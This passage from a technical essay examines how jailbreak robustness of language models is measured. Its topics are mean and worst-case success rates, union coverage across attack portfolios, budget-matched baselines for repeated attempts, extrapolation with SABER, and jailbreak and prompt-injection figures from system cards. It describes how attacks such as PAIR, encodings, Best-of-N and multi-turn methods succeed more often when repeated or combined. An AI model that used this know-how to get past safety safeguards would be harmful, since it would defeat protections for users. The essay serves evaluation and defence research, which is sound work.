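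Dai and colleagues use "worst case" differently, to mean the attack that produced the lowest accuracy over the whole set of pictures, so their figure resembles the highest single ASR. Taking the worst attack for each picture would have given the same or lower accuracy.

One type of attack can dominate a worst-case figure. When the researchers trained a model for longer, its average score rose but its worst-case score fell. The fall came from elastic distortions, which stretch and warp the picture, rather than a general trade-off between the two scores. On every other type of attack, the worst-case score rose. Anyone who reports a worst-case figure should also name the attack behind it, so that readers can distinguish a general weakness from a specific one.

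### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic applies unchanged to jailbreaks, as does the argument that per-request results make models easier to compare. The meaning of the worst case is less clear, because text has no equivalent of a limit on how far each pixel may change.

When attackers can alter an input only within a fixed limit, there is a true worst case, and each useful new attack brings the estimate closer to it. Jailbreakers have no such limit, since they can send almost any text over any number of turns. Union coverage therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and a figure of 30% doesn't mean that the other 70% of requests are safe.

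Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack on an image model should always succeed eventually if there is no limit on how much it may alter the picture, if only by turning it into a different picture. They recommend reporting how large an alteration the attack needed instead of how often it succeeded. For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to the size of the alteration is effort, such as the number of attempts or the cost. This is a good reason to report success within k attempts as a curve over k, not just at one value.

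Random responses also make attack results harder to combine. Some defences for image classifiers deliberately add randomness. To test these, Croce and Hein ran each attack five times and used the attack that did best on average for each image. The combined accuracy was up to 3.8 points below that of the best single attack, compared with 2.2 points for the models without randomness. Part of this larger gap may be luck if they used the same five runs both to choose the attack and to score it.

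Goodfellow suggested averaging over repeated runs for a similar reason. An altered picture that works in testing may fail when the attacker uses it for real. Averaging makes sense for a jailbreak that someone wants to share or reuse, but less sense when the attacker wants one answer, because a single success provides it. For that attacker, testers should count a request as broken after any success, since averaging would understate the risk.

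Judging may be the hardest problem to solve. A program can check an image classifier's answer against the correct label, but a jailbreak judge has to assess whether a response is harmful, and it sometimes flags responses that aren't. The worst-case rule counts a request as broken if the judge flags any response to it, so every added attack is another chance for a false alarm. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding attacks doesn't by itself raise the share of responses that the judge gets wrong.

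The image results also don't show whether the best single attack comes close to the worst case for language models. A role-play story and a cipher seem to have less in common than two searches under the same pixel limit, so I expect gaps more like those of Maini and colleagues than those in AutoAttack. This is a guess from analogy, and it could be wrong if safety training leaves a model weak on the same requests whatever the attack.

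### What developers and testers report

OpenAI now reports jailbreak results under more than one rule. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models wrote to get past GPT models. The score is a mean over prompts, the share for which the model refuses to give unsafe help. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced no training data for Astra, which makes the test a better check on whether Astra's robustness generalises. The comparison with older models is less fair because OpenAI designed the prompts specifically to break those models.

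OpenAI separately reported average refusal rates for Astra's cybersecurity safeguards of 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The improvement is large, but an average is a poor measure of the worst case. If each request came in ten attacked versions, a failure rate of 8.5% could mean that at least one attack succeeded on 8.5% of the requests, if the model failed to refuse the same ones in every version, or on as many as 85%, if it never failed on more than one version of a request.

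The other jailbreak test in the system card uses attackers that converse with the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, and it plots this success rate against n. The rate equals 100% minus the attackers' success rate within n attempts. This test is more informative about a persistent attacker than the fixed set is, but it doesn't separate the effect of using different attackers from the effect of trying more often. Both tests also leave out the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so they probably overstate how easily someone could jailbreak the finished product.

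The system card contains a similar contrast for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, averaged over queries. The security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks of its own, estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests use different attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the difference comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. A 0.21% failure rate per query grows to about 3% over 15 independent queries.

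The Astra card's jailbreak tests do not include goodness@0.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, lists only the multi-turn test under jailbreaks. OpenAI seems to have moved from measuring the worst tenth of a fixed list to measuring success over a growing number of attempts. This is a better way to estimate what a determined attacker can do, because a single attack that always works counts in full as soon as the attacker tries it. But the test is hard for outsiders to repeat because the attackers come from OpenAI's internal exercises.

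MLCommons uses a mean over attacks as its main figure, but also proposes reporting union coverage. FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, which amounts to applying a threshold to each attack's ASR. In its 2025 public test, Anthropic counted the people who got every answer, with no limit on attempts.

A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and both results could be correct. With the full success table and the number of attempts for each entry, a reader could calculate the mean, the highest single ASR and the worst case in a few minutes.

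## How much a set of attacks adds to its best member

Few jailbreak evaluations publish a full success table, but some researchers have used their own tables to measure the union gap. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how many more requests an attacker can break by trying many configurations of one attack instead of only the best one. Carsten Maple also led the MLCommons benchmark, which is a separate study.

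### Configurations of a single attack

The three researchers tested two attacks on small open models. They drew 100 requests from HarmBench, in proportion to its seven harm categories, and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

In the first attack, PAIR, an attacker language model writes a prompt, reads the target's response and revises the prompt. The researchers varied the attacker's style of persuasion (role play, logical argument or appeal to authority) and the number of rounds it got (one, two or three), giving nine configurations. The second attack teaches the target a letter-substitution code through examples, then sends the request in that code. They varied how many of the 26 letters the code left unchanged and how many examples they gave, for 36 configurations.

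| Attack | Model | Best single ASR | Mean ASR | Union coverage | Union gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B (2023) | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 19 points |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 18 points |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B (2023) | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 19 points |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 33 points |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 26 points |

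For PAIR, the mean covers all nine configurations, but the union covers only the three styles at three rounds each. Including the shorter runs in the union could have raised it but not lowered it.

The appeal to authority was the most successful of the three styles on both models, whatever the number of rounds, but the other two still added a lot. On Mistral-7B, they raised the share of requests broken by 24 percentage points after one round, 28 after two and 19 after three. The gain was smaller after three rounds partly because the appeal to authority alone already broke 69% of requests, which left at most 31 points for the others to add.

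These unions are close to what we would expect if each style broke an independent random set of requests. With three rounds on Mistral-7B, the styles had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%. Independent sets of those sizes would cover 1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31), or about 93% of requests, compared with the measured 88%. With one round, the same calculation gives 49%, and the measured figure was 48%. So the styles overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. They may exploit different weaknesses, or success on any one run may be largely luck, in which case repeating the best style might have worked nearly as well.

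The encoding results are harder to interpret because the best configuration on all three models left all 26 letters unchanged. The request was therefore in plain English and followed some examples of a code that changed nothing. The six configurations like this covered 95 of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B, 83 of the 85 that succeeded on Qwen3-0.6B, and 31 of the 43 that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B. If we count only the configurations that changed letters, the best ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was 8% and union coverage was 16%, compared with 4% and 12% on Qwen3-0.6B. The gap between best ASR and union coverage is then 8 points on each of these two models, instead of 26 and 33.

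Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also didn't report how often the models answered the same requests without an attack. This baseline can be high for open models. In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-weight models with an attack that presents a request as part of an artwork, and also asked them the same questions directly. Their judge classified 62% of the responses to the attack as harmful, and 42% of the responses to the direct questions. Some of the coverage in the table above may likewise consist of requests that the models would have answered anyway.

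The study also covers only two attacks and three models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left out frontier models because of the cost. They ran each configuration once per request, so the encoding union gets 36 tries per request, while the best configuration gets one. That also gives the judge 36 chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. Each union also combines configurations of only one attack. The study is good evidence that testing a single configuration can miss many vulnerable requests on a weak model, but much weaker evidence about how large the gap would be for a frontier model or a mix of attack families.

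### How typical the headline figure is

The same researchers proposed a second statistic, the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), for the distance between an attack's best configuration and its average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

VSM is 0 if every configuration has the same ASR and approaches 1 if only a few of many configurations work. The expected ASR of a randomly chosen configuration is (1 − VSM) times that of the best one. The encoding attack had a VSM of 0.80 on Mistral-7B, so a random configuration would achieve about a fifth of the best one's 81% ASR on average. Its VSM was 0.86 and 0.84 on the other two models. PAIR's VSM was lower, at 0.43 on Mistral-7B and 0.31 on Qwen3-0.6B.

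VSM measures how typical the headline ASR is, while union coverage measures the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks, so neither can replace the other. If an attack has two configurations, each with an ASR of 50%, VSM is 0, but union coverage is 50% if they break the same requests and 100% if they break different ones. If one configuration breaks 80% of requests and nine others break none, VSM is 0.9, but union coverage is still 80% because the other nine add nothing.

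VSM also depends heavily on which configurations the tester included. On Qwen3-0.6B, the 24 encoding configurations that left 13 or fewer letters unchanged never worked. Removing them would lower VSM from 0.86 to 0.59 but leave union coverage at 85%. Comparing only the three-round versions of PAIR on Mistral-7B lowers VSM from 0.43 to 0.14, because most of the variation came from the number of rounds and not from the style of persuasion. VSM is useful for checking whether a paper's headline result depends on a lucky or carefully tuned setting, but two attacks' values are comparable only if their testers varied similar settings over similar ranges.

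### Eleven different attacks

The closest thing to a measured union across different attacks comes from a test of models that accept both text and images. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. Five rewrote the request in another form of text, such as formal logic, classical Chinese or computer code, and six put it into an image. Each attack got one try per request, and the model always produced its most probable next word.

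On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, the code attack was the best single attack, with an ASR of 59%. Union coverage was 30 points higher, at 89%. On a second small model, InternVL3-8B, union coverage was 94%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that averages across attacks understate the attacker's success about fourfold, but union coverage on the undefended Qwen model was about 1.5 times the ASR of the best single attack.

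The eleven attacks contributed unevenly to the extra coverage. On 17 of the 100 requests, only the code attack succeeded, so removing it would have lowered coverage by 17 percentage points. Removing any one of eight other attacks would not have changed coverage.

The gap persisted when the researchers added a guard, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the target. Across five guards, the best single ASR on the Qwen model ranged from 36% to 61%, union coverage from 66% to 84%, and the gap between them from 23 to 37 points. Union coverage for a given guard changed by up to 10 points when they repeated the tests, so differences of a few points between guards mean little, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be noise.

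A defence can look much better against one attack than against the whole set. The team also tested a published defence that rewords each prompt several times and returns a response in line with the majority. It cut the ASR of the code attack, previously the best, from 59% to 2%, but union coverage fell only from 89% to 81%. The best attack was now one that hides the request among harmless items in an image, and its ASR rose from 34% to 51%.

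These results cover a narrower range than "eleven different attacks" suggests. All eleven change the form of the request, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out persona role play, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks that use other languages or lists of examples. Some taxonomies would put most of the eleven in one family. The measured gap is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker gains by combining an encoding with, say, persuasion.

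### Frontier models

As of December 2026, no study appears to have published union coverage across attack families for a frontier model. Some evaluations of other models are large enough to calculate it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models with the same judge. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik et al., 2026) tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models with 11,279 requests and judged about 12 million responses. It studied how an attacker could learn which jailbreak to use, and excluded closed models from the main experiments because of the cost.

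The best available evidence for frontier models is limits on union coverage, like those calculated earlier for Fable 5.1 from Franco's counts. The table extends them to the other two models.

| Model | Best single ASR | Minimum union coverage | Maximum union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

The first two rows combine tree search, PAIR, one-shot persuasion and static obfuscation, though Franco ran PAIR on only some of the requests. The last row combines only tree search and persuasion.

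The gaps are at most 8.3, 2.9 and 7.6 percentage points, far below the 18 to 33 points that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found on small models. But the attacks succeed much less often on these models, which limits how large a gap in percentage points can be. A full set of attacks could still succeed on almost twice as many requests on Opus 4.8 as tree search alone. The ratio of union coverage to the best single ASR is therefore worth reporting alongside the difference.

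An attack can't add more requests to the union than it breaks on its own, so the counts put an upper bound on what each attack adds. Static obfuscation, which includes ciphers and fixed role-play templates, succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, in almost 47,000 attempts on each. It could have added at most 1.0 and 0.2 percentage points to the union's success rate, even if none of its successes overlapped with those of other attacks. A large set of attacks may therefore add little to its best member if most of them rarely succeed. Franco kept the judges' individual verdicts, so the exact unions should be easy to calculate.

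A larger comparison suggests that one attack may dominate on other frontier models too. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for robustness to PAIR, direct jailbreaks and ciphers. GPT-5 scored 75.0, 98.8 and 96.8, and Gemini 3 scored 20.0, 94.9 and 96.2. If we treat the shortfall from 100 as an ASR and assume that the three tests used the same requests, union coverage would be between 25% and 29% for GPT-5 and between 80% and 89% for Gemini 3, with PAIR alone accounting for most of it in both cases.

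Public competitions have not filled the gap in the evidence. In the challenge that led to *Guarding the Guardrails*, only one technique, which places a request in a harmless-looking context, featured in at least one successful attack on each of the nine tasks. Counted by task, the other techniques added nothing, so the union gap was zero. However, 36 people had used that technique, and some successful attacks combined several techniques. With so few tasks and so many attempts at each, the count can't show how much the other techniques would have added for a single attacker.

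### The best attack changes from model to model

An attacker who chooses the attack that did best across other models may start with a much lower ASR than the best single attack on the target would achieve. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four attacks, from four different families in their taxonomy, each came first or joint first on at least one model.

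The attack with the highest average ASR rewrites a request and nests it inside an ordinary task. It succeeded on 79.5% of requests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on none for Qwen2.5-Max, where a multi-turn attack reached 73%. A score-guided search had an ASR of at least 91% on six models and at most 5% on the other four. A template attack had the highest ASR on Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 64%, but succeeded on only 1% of requests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

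Always using the attack with the highest average ASR would have given about 66% across the ten models. Using the best attack for each model would have given 86%, a gain of nearly 20 points even without choosing a different attack for each request. Shukla and colleagues saw the same pattern on newer open models. Their method for learning which jailbreak to use raised ASR on OpenAI's gpt-oss models by around 40% compared with the jailbreaks that were strongest on average across models.

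Xu and colleagues measure how widely an attack works by dividing its success rate on each model by the sum of its success rates on all models, then squaring these shares and adding them up. With ten models, the result is 0.10 for an attack that works equally well on all of them and 1 for an attack that works on only one. The multi-turn attack scored 0.11 and the score-guided search 0.16. As with ASR, this index can't be used to tell whether two attacks complement each other.

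Defences can also change the ranking. Xu and colleagues tested five, including one that checks the model's internal activity for signs of an attack. On Mistral-7B, this defence cut the score-guided search's ASR from 91% to zero and most other attacks' ASR to almost zero. But it removed only 32% of the multi-turn attack's successes, lowering its ASR from 76% to about 52%. Applying the published reductions to all 13 attacks lowers the mean ASR from 62% to about 7%, but union coverage is still at least about 52%, because the multi-turn attack alone succeeds on that share of requests.

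## Different attacks or only more attempts

In most of the comparisons so far, the portfolio got one attempt at each request for every attack or configuration it contained, while the best single attack got only one. Part of the union gap could therefore come from repeated attempts, which an attacker can also make with a single attack. To separate the effect of using different attacks from that of repetition, we first need to know how much repetition alone raises the success rate.

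### How success grows with repetition

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, applies to one request at a time. Using an attack's ASR as p gives the right answer only if all requests are equally hard. In the table below, two imaginary attacks both have an expected ASR of 10% on a single attempt. The first has a 10% chance of success on every request. The second has a 28% chance on a third of the requests, 1.9% on another third and 0.1% on the rest.

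| Attempts per request | Equal requests | Unequal requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 88% |

The second attack breaks nearly all of the easy requests within ten attempts, and after that its new successes have to come from requests it is unlikely to break. Unequal difficulty always slows the rise in the average success rate, because (1 − p)^N, the chance that all N attempts fail, is a convex function of p. Its average over unequal requests is therefore at least as high as its value at the average p.

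In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in results for Best-of-N, an attack that keeps making small random changes to a request until one version works. The results covered 159 HarmBench requests and models available in 2024. The chance of failure on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, N, but the average over requests usually fell only as a power of N, which is much slower. The team proved that the average falls as N^(−b) when the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, so the speed at high N depends on how many requests are extremely hard but not impossible. Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the decline, and the average failure rate fell faster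 than any power law.

### How far the plain request gets

In the earlier comparison of 89% with 31%, one method had 392 responses per request and the other had one. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the first method to see how much of its success came from the number of responses. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the original 49 sampling settings, and added two settings with higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random.

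On Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023, a single response succeeded on about 20% of the requests under almost every sampling setting. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and over 49 tries even a small chance can make a success likely. The sampling settings mattered mainly because the method counted any success among many responses. A fairer test would also have given the rival attack, GCG, 392 tries, which could have come from the 500 intermediate prompts that its search produces for each request.

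The same team then tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The requests came from a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which one plain attempt had a 31% success rate on this model. The best jailbreak in that comparison reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%, although they too had around 50 tries per request.

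The 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Some of the requests were also so mild that answering them would break no policy, and 50 responses give a judge 50 chances to wrongly flag a harmless one. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that an elaborate jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request until someone has tested both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend requiring any new attack scored on its best of K attempts to outperform K attempts at the plain request. They suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline.

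### Predicting many attempts from few

Running every attack a thousand times on every request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, proposed a way to predict the result from a smaller test. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the expected share of unbroken requests, which for large N is approximately

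1 − ASR(N) ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant C doesn't depend on N, so α alone determines how fast the remaining failures shrink. Ten times as many attempts leave 43% of the previous failures if α is 0.37, and 69% if α is 0.16.

Testers first make n attempts at each request and fit α and β to the counts of successes. The version of SABER that usually worked best then starts from the measured ASR at n attempts and extrapolates:

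1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, on 159 HarmBench requests. They made 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true rates. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR at 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

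The baseline takes each request's observed success rate, p, and estimates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N. It therefore treats a request with no observed successes as impossible to break. But if a request's true success probability is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and less than a 1% chance that 1,000 will. SABER does better because it uses the other requests to estimate how many of those with no successes are hard to break rather than impossible.

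The fitted curves also show why the best single attack can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a language model trained to write jailbreaking suffixes and random changes to letters and capitals. On one attempt, the fitted curves give an ASR of about 27% for the suffix model and 15% for the random changes. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffix model. The random changes had an α of 0.37, and the suffix model had an α of 0.16.

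I'd trust SABER for modest extrapolations but not very large ones. The Beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The basic model also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests has no chance of breaking, so ASR levels off at 1 − π. However, a limited test may not distinguish impossible requests from very hard ones.

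*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the fixed exponent. Biroli's model assumes fewer extremely hard requests, so the exponent keeps rising as N grows. Biroli fitted this model and the Beta model to 100 prompt variants per request on two Qwen2.5 models from 2024, then made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. Beyond the fitted range, the predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 for Biroli's model. For the Beta model, it was off by about 1.7 on one Qwen model and almost 2 on the other. In an audit on one of the Qwen models, humans agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts, but Biroli's model also predicted better than the Beta model under a stricter judge.

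A rising exponent would mean that SABER underestimates success at high N, and Feng and colleagues found that it tended to do so. The two predictive models were about equally accurate up to roughly 300 attempts on the smaller Qwen model, but their accuracy diverged somewhat earlier on the larger one. Portfolios in current studies rarely use more than a few dozen attempts per request, so the dispute matters little for them.

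### The PAIR figures again

The PAIR study by Maple and colleagues, described in the previous section, combined three styles of persuasion, trying each once on every request. It did not test a single style three times on each request, but the published figures let us work out the range in which the result of such a test would fall.

With one round on Mistral-7B, the three styles had ASRs of 19%, 17% and 24%, and their union was 48%, almost exactly the 49% expected if successes were independent. Consider two very different explanations for this match:

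- *Luck.* Every request is equally hard, and each style has the same chance on all of them. Using the best style three times would break 1 − 0.76³, or 56% of requests, which is better than using all three styles.
- *Fixed differences.* Each style always breaks its own set of requests and never any others, and the sets overlap as if someone had drawn them at random. Using the best style three times would still break only 24%, so having all three doubles the attacker's success.

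Both explanations predict the same three ASRs and the same union. They also give the upper and lower limits for repetition, because unequal difficulty can only lower the 56% and extra attempts can't lower the 24%. The table gives this range for every number of rounds in the study.

| Model | Rounds | Best style | Union of three styles | Union if independent | Best style three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
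| Mistral-7B | 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% | 24–56% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% | 47–85% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% | 69–97% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% | 35–73% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% | 61–94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% | 75–98% |

In all six cases, the union falls within the range that repetition could produce, so the union gap alone doesn't show that the styles succeed on different requests.

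The truth is probably somewhere between the extremes, and the curves that Feng and colleagues fitted suggest a plausible range. Suppose that requests vary in difficulty for the best PAIR style as much as they did for one of the three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. I kept α + β from each attack's fit and set the average success probability to 24%. Three tries would then break about 35% of requests with the suffix writer's variation, 45% with that of the random changes, and 50% with that of the third attack, a reasoning model trained to write jailbreaks. The measured union was 48%, so using different styles would raise the share of requests broken by 13 points or 3 points, or lower it by 2. These figures are only a rough guide because the attacks and the model differ from those in the PAIR study, but all three estimates of variation come from real attacks.

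One comparison in the study involves roughly equal numbers of responses. An attacker gets up to three responses from the model by trying three styles for one round each, or one style for three rounds. Trying three styles broke 48% of requests on Mistral-7B and 66% on Qwen3-0.6B, while three rounds of one style broke 69% and 75%. An attacker limited to three responses would therefore have done better to keep revising one prompt than to try all three styles. The extra rounds aren't pure repetition, since PAIR uses each refusal to revise its prompt, but they require only one attack.

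The encoding attack in the same study provides similar evidence. Six of its configurations left the request in plain English and differed only in how many examples came before it, so they were close to repeating one attack. Together, those six exceeded the best single configuration by 14 points on Mistral-7B, 31 on Qwen3-0.6B and 14 on Llama-3.1-8B. The union of all configurations exceeded it by 19, 33 and 26 points, so near-repetitions accounted for most of the gap on the first two models.

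This problem affects some published gaps less than others. When Zhang and colleagues tested eleven attacks, the model always chose its most probable next word, so sending the same prompt again should have produced the same answer. Their 30-point gap came from changing the input. But they didn't test small random changes to the best attack's prompt, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

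### The equal-budget baseline

The missing control is to give the best single attack as many attempts as the whole portfolio. Suppose the portfolio allots k(a) attempts per request to each attack a, for a total of B. With independent attempts, its expected union coverage is

U = average over i of {1 − product over a of [1 − p(i,a)]^k(a)}.

The equal-budget baseline uses all B attempts on one attack:

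R = max over a of {average over i of [1 − (1 − p(i,a))^B]}.

If S is the ASR of the best single attack as originally reported, the union gap splits into two parts:

U − S = (R − S) + (U − R).

The first part is the attacker's gain from more attempts, and the second is the gain from using different attacks. The second part can be negative if the other attacks are weak enough that using them wastes attempts. In the one-round PAIR test on Mistral-7B, U is 48% and S is 24%, but R could be anywhere from 24% to 56%. Using different styles could therefore have added up to 24 percentage points or subtracted up to 8.

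The formula for R picks the attack that is best after B attempts rather than after one. On GPT-4.1-mini with a budget of 15 or more, for example, a baseline that repeated the suffix writer would be too weak and would make the portfolio look better than it should. If testing every attack at full budget is impractical, testers can run a few attempts of each, extrapolate, and give the full budget to the two or three most promising.

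Testers also have to decide what counts as repeating an attack. Many attacks write a new prompt each time, so a tester could use a fresh prompt for every attempt or send one prompt repeatedly. Biroli found that the two options work about equally well for the first few responses, after which repeating the same prompt brings diminishing returns. By Biroli's fitted values, returns start to diminish at roughly six to nine responses on the two Qwen models. If one version of a prompt is hopeless, sending it again doesn't help much. The baseline should therefore use fresh prompts wherever the attack can produce them, as a real attacker would.

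The formula for R doesn't apply to attacks that adapt to refusals, so testers have to run the longer attack to measure its success. They could extend one conversation or search, or restart it several times. The PAIR study ran each configuration once to keep repeated sampling out of the comparison. This is sensible for comparing individual styles, but combining the three runs into a union brings repeated sampling back in. The right control for the three-round union of 88% would be up to nine responses with the appeal to authority, in either three separate runs or one longer run.

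Matching budgets is harder when attacks work in different ways. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack may outperform another because it writes better prompts, controls the conversation better or simply has a larger search budget. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) tries to control for budget by giving multi-turn attacks one conversation of at most five turns and setting the single-turn attacks to make roughly the same number of calls to the target model. The same rule would work for a portfolio. Counting responses from the target is a reasonable default, but testers should also report computing power if some attacks need far more of it to write each prompt.

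The control needn't be expensive if testers save every result. Suppose they have made n independent attempts with one attack on a request, and c succeeded. The chance that a random selection of N of those attempts contains at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate for three attempts is 53%. Averaging over requests gives the whole curve up to n attempts without any new runs. For larger budgets, SABER can extend the curve. Spreading attempts over many requests also helps, up to a point. With about 800 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got a lower prediction error from ten attempts at each of 80 requests than from 20 attempts at each of 40, or five at each of 159.

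A judge whose verdicts vary between runs can make repeated attempts look more successful than they are. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on open models and found that ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. Testers should use the same judge at zero temperature for the portfolio and the baseline, so that random variation in the verdicts doesn't inflate either score.

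Even a good baseline applies only to the budget at which testers measure it. Different attacks matter most on requests that the best attack can never break, however often it is repeated. If such requests exist, R levels off as B grows, while U can keep rising. But a hundred failures don't prove that the attack can never break a request. At the usual 95% confidence level, its success probability could still be up to about 3% per attempt, and at 3%, another hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of breaking the request.

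## Measuring how attacks complement one another

A second attack may add more than a repeat of the first, depending on whether the two tend to succeed on the same requests. For two attacks, a single number measures this tendency and leads to an exact formula for their union coverage.

### Two attacks

Suppose an attacker tries attacks a and b once each on request i, and the result of one try doesn't affect the other. Both fail with probability [1 − p(i,a)] × [1 − p(i,b)]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so over all requests

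chance that both fail = [1 − ASR(a)] × [1 − ASR(b)] + Cov(a,b),

where Cov(a,b) is the average over requests of [p(i,a) − ASR(a)] × [p(i,b) − ASR(b)]. Strictly, the last term should be the covariance of the failure probabilities, but switching from success to failure reverses both signs and leaves the product unchanged. The covariance is positive if the attacks tend to do well on the same requests and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Union coverage is 1 minus the chance that both fail.

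If two attacks each succeed 80% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the other half, both have an ASR of 45%. Their union coverage, however, depends on how much the halves on which they usually succeed overlap.

| Strong halves | Covariance | Both fail | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same half | 0.1225 | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Unrelated halves | 0 | 30.25% | 69.75% |
| Opposite halves | −0.1225 | 18% | 82% |

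The top row also gives the result of using one attack twice, because an attack's covariance with itself is its variance. If a and b have equal ASRs, the advantage of trying b instead of repeating a is therefore the variance of p(i,a) minus Cov(a,b), which is 0, 12.25 and 24.5 percentage points in the three rows. If b has a lower ASR than a, the advantage shrinks by [1 − ASR(a)] times the difference between their ASRs.

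Zero covariance alone doesn't show that a second attack is worth adding. If every request is equally hard for a, then a's variance is also zero, and b adds no more than another try with a would. This would be the case if luck explained the PAIR results.

The formula also helps to narrow the range for Fable 5.1, where the union coverage of tree search and persuasion is between 9.4% and 16.4%, based on Franco's counts. With zero covariance, it would be 15.7%. If some requests are easier than others for both attacks, which seems likely, the true figure is below 15.7%.

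### Programs that fail together

Software engineers worked out this mathematics in the 1980s to make critical software more reliable. Several teams can write the same program without communicating, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a few mediocre ones make a very reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that developing programs separately isn't enough to make their failures independent. They defined an input's difficulty as the probability that a program picked at random from all those programmers might write would fail on it. Two programs picked this way fail independently on any given input, but over all inputs they fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. The excess equals the variance of the difficulty.

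They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent. The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. For one plausible but invented distribution of difficulty, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that pushing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

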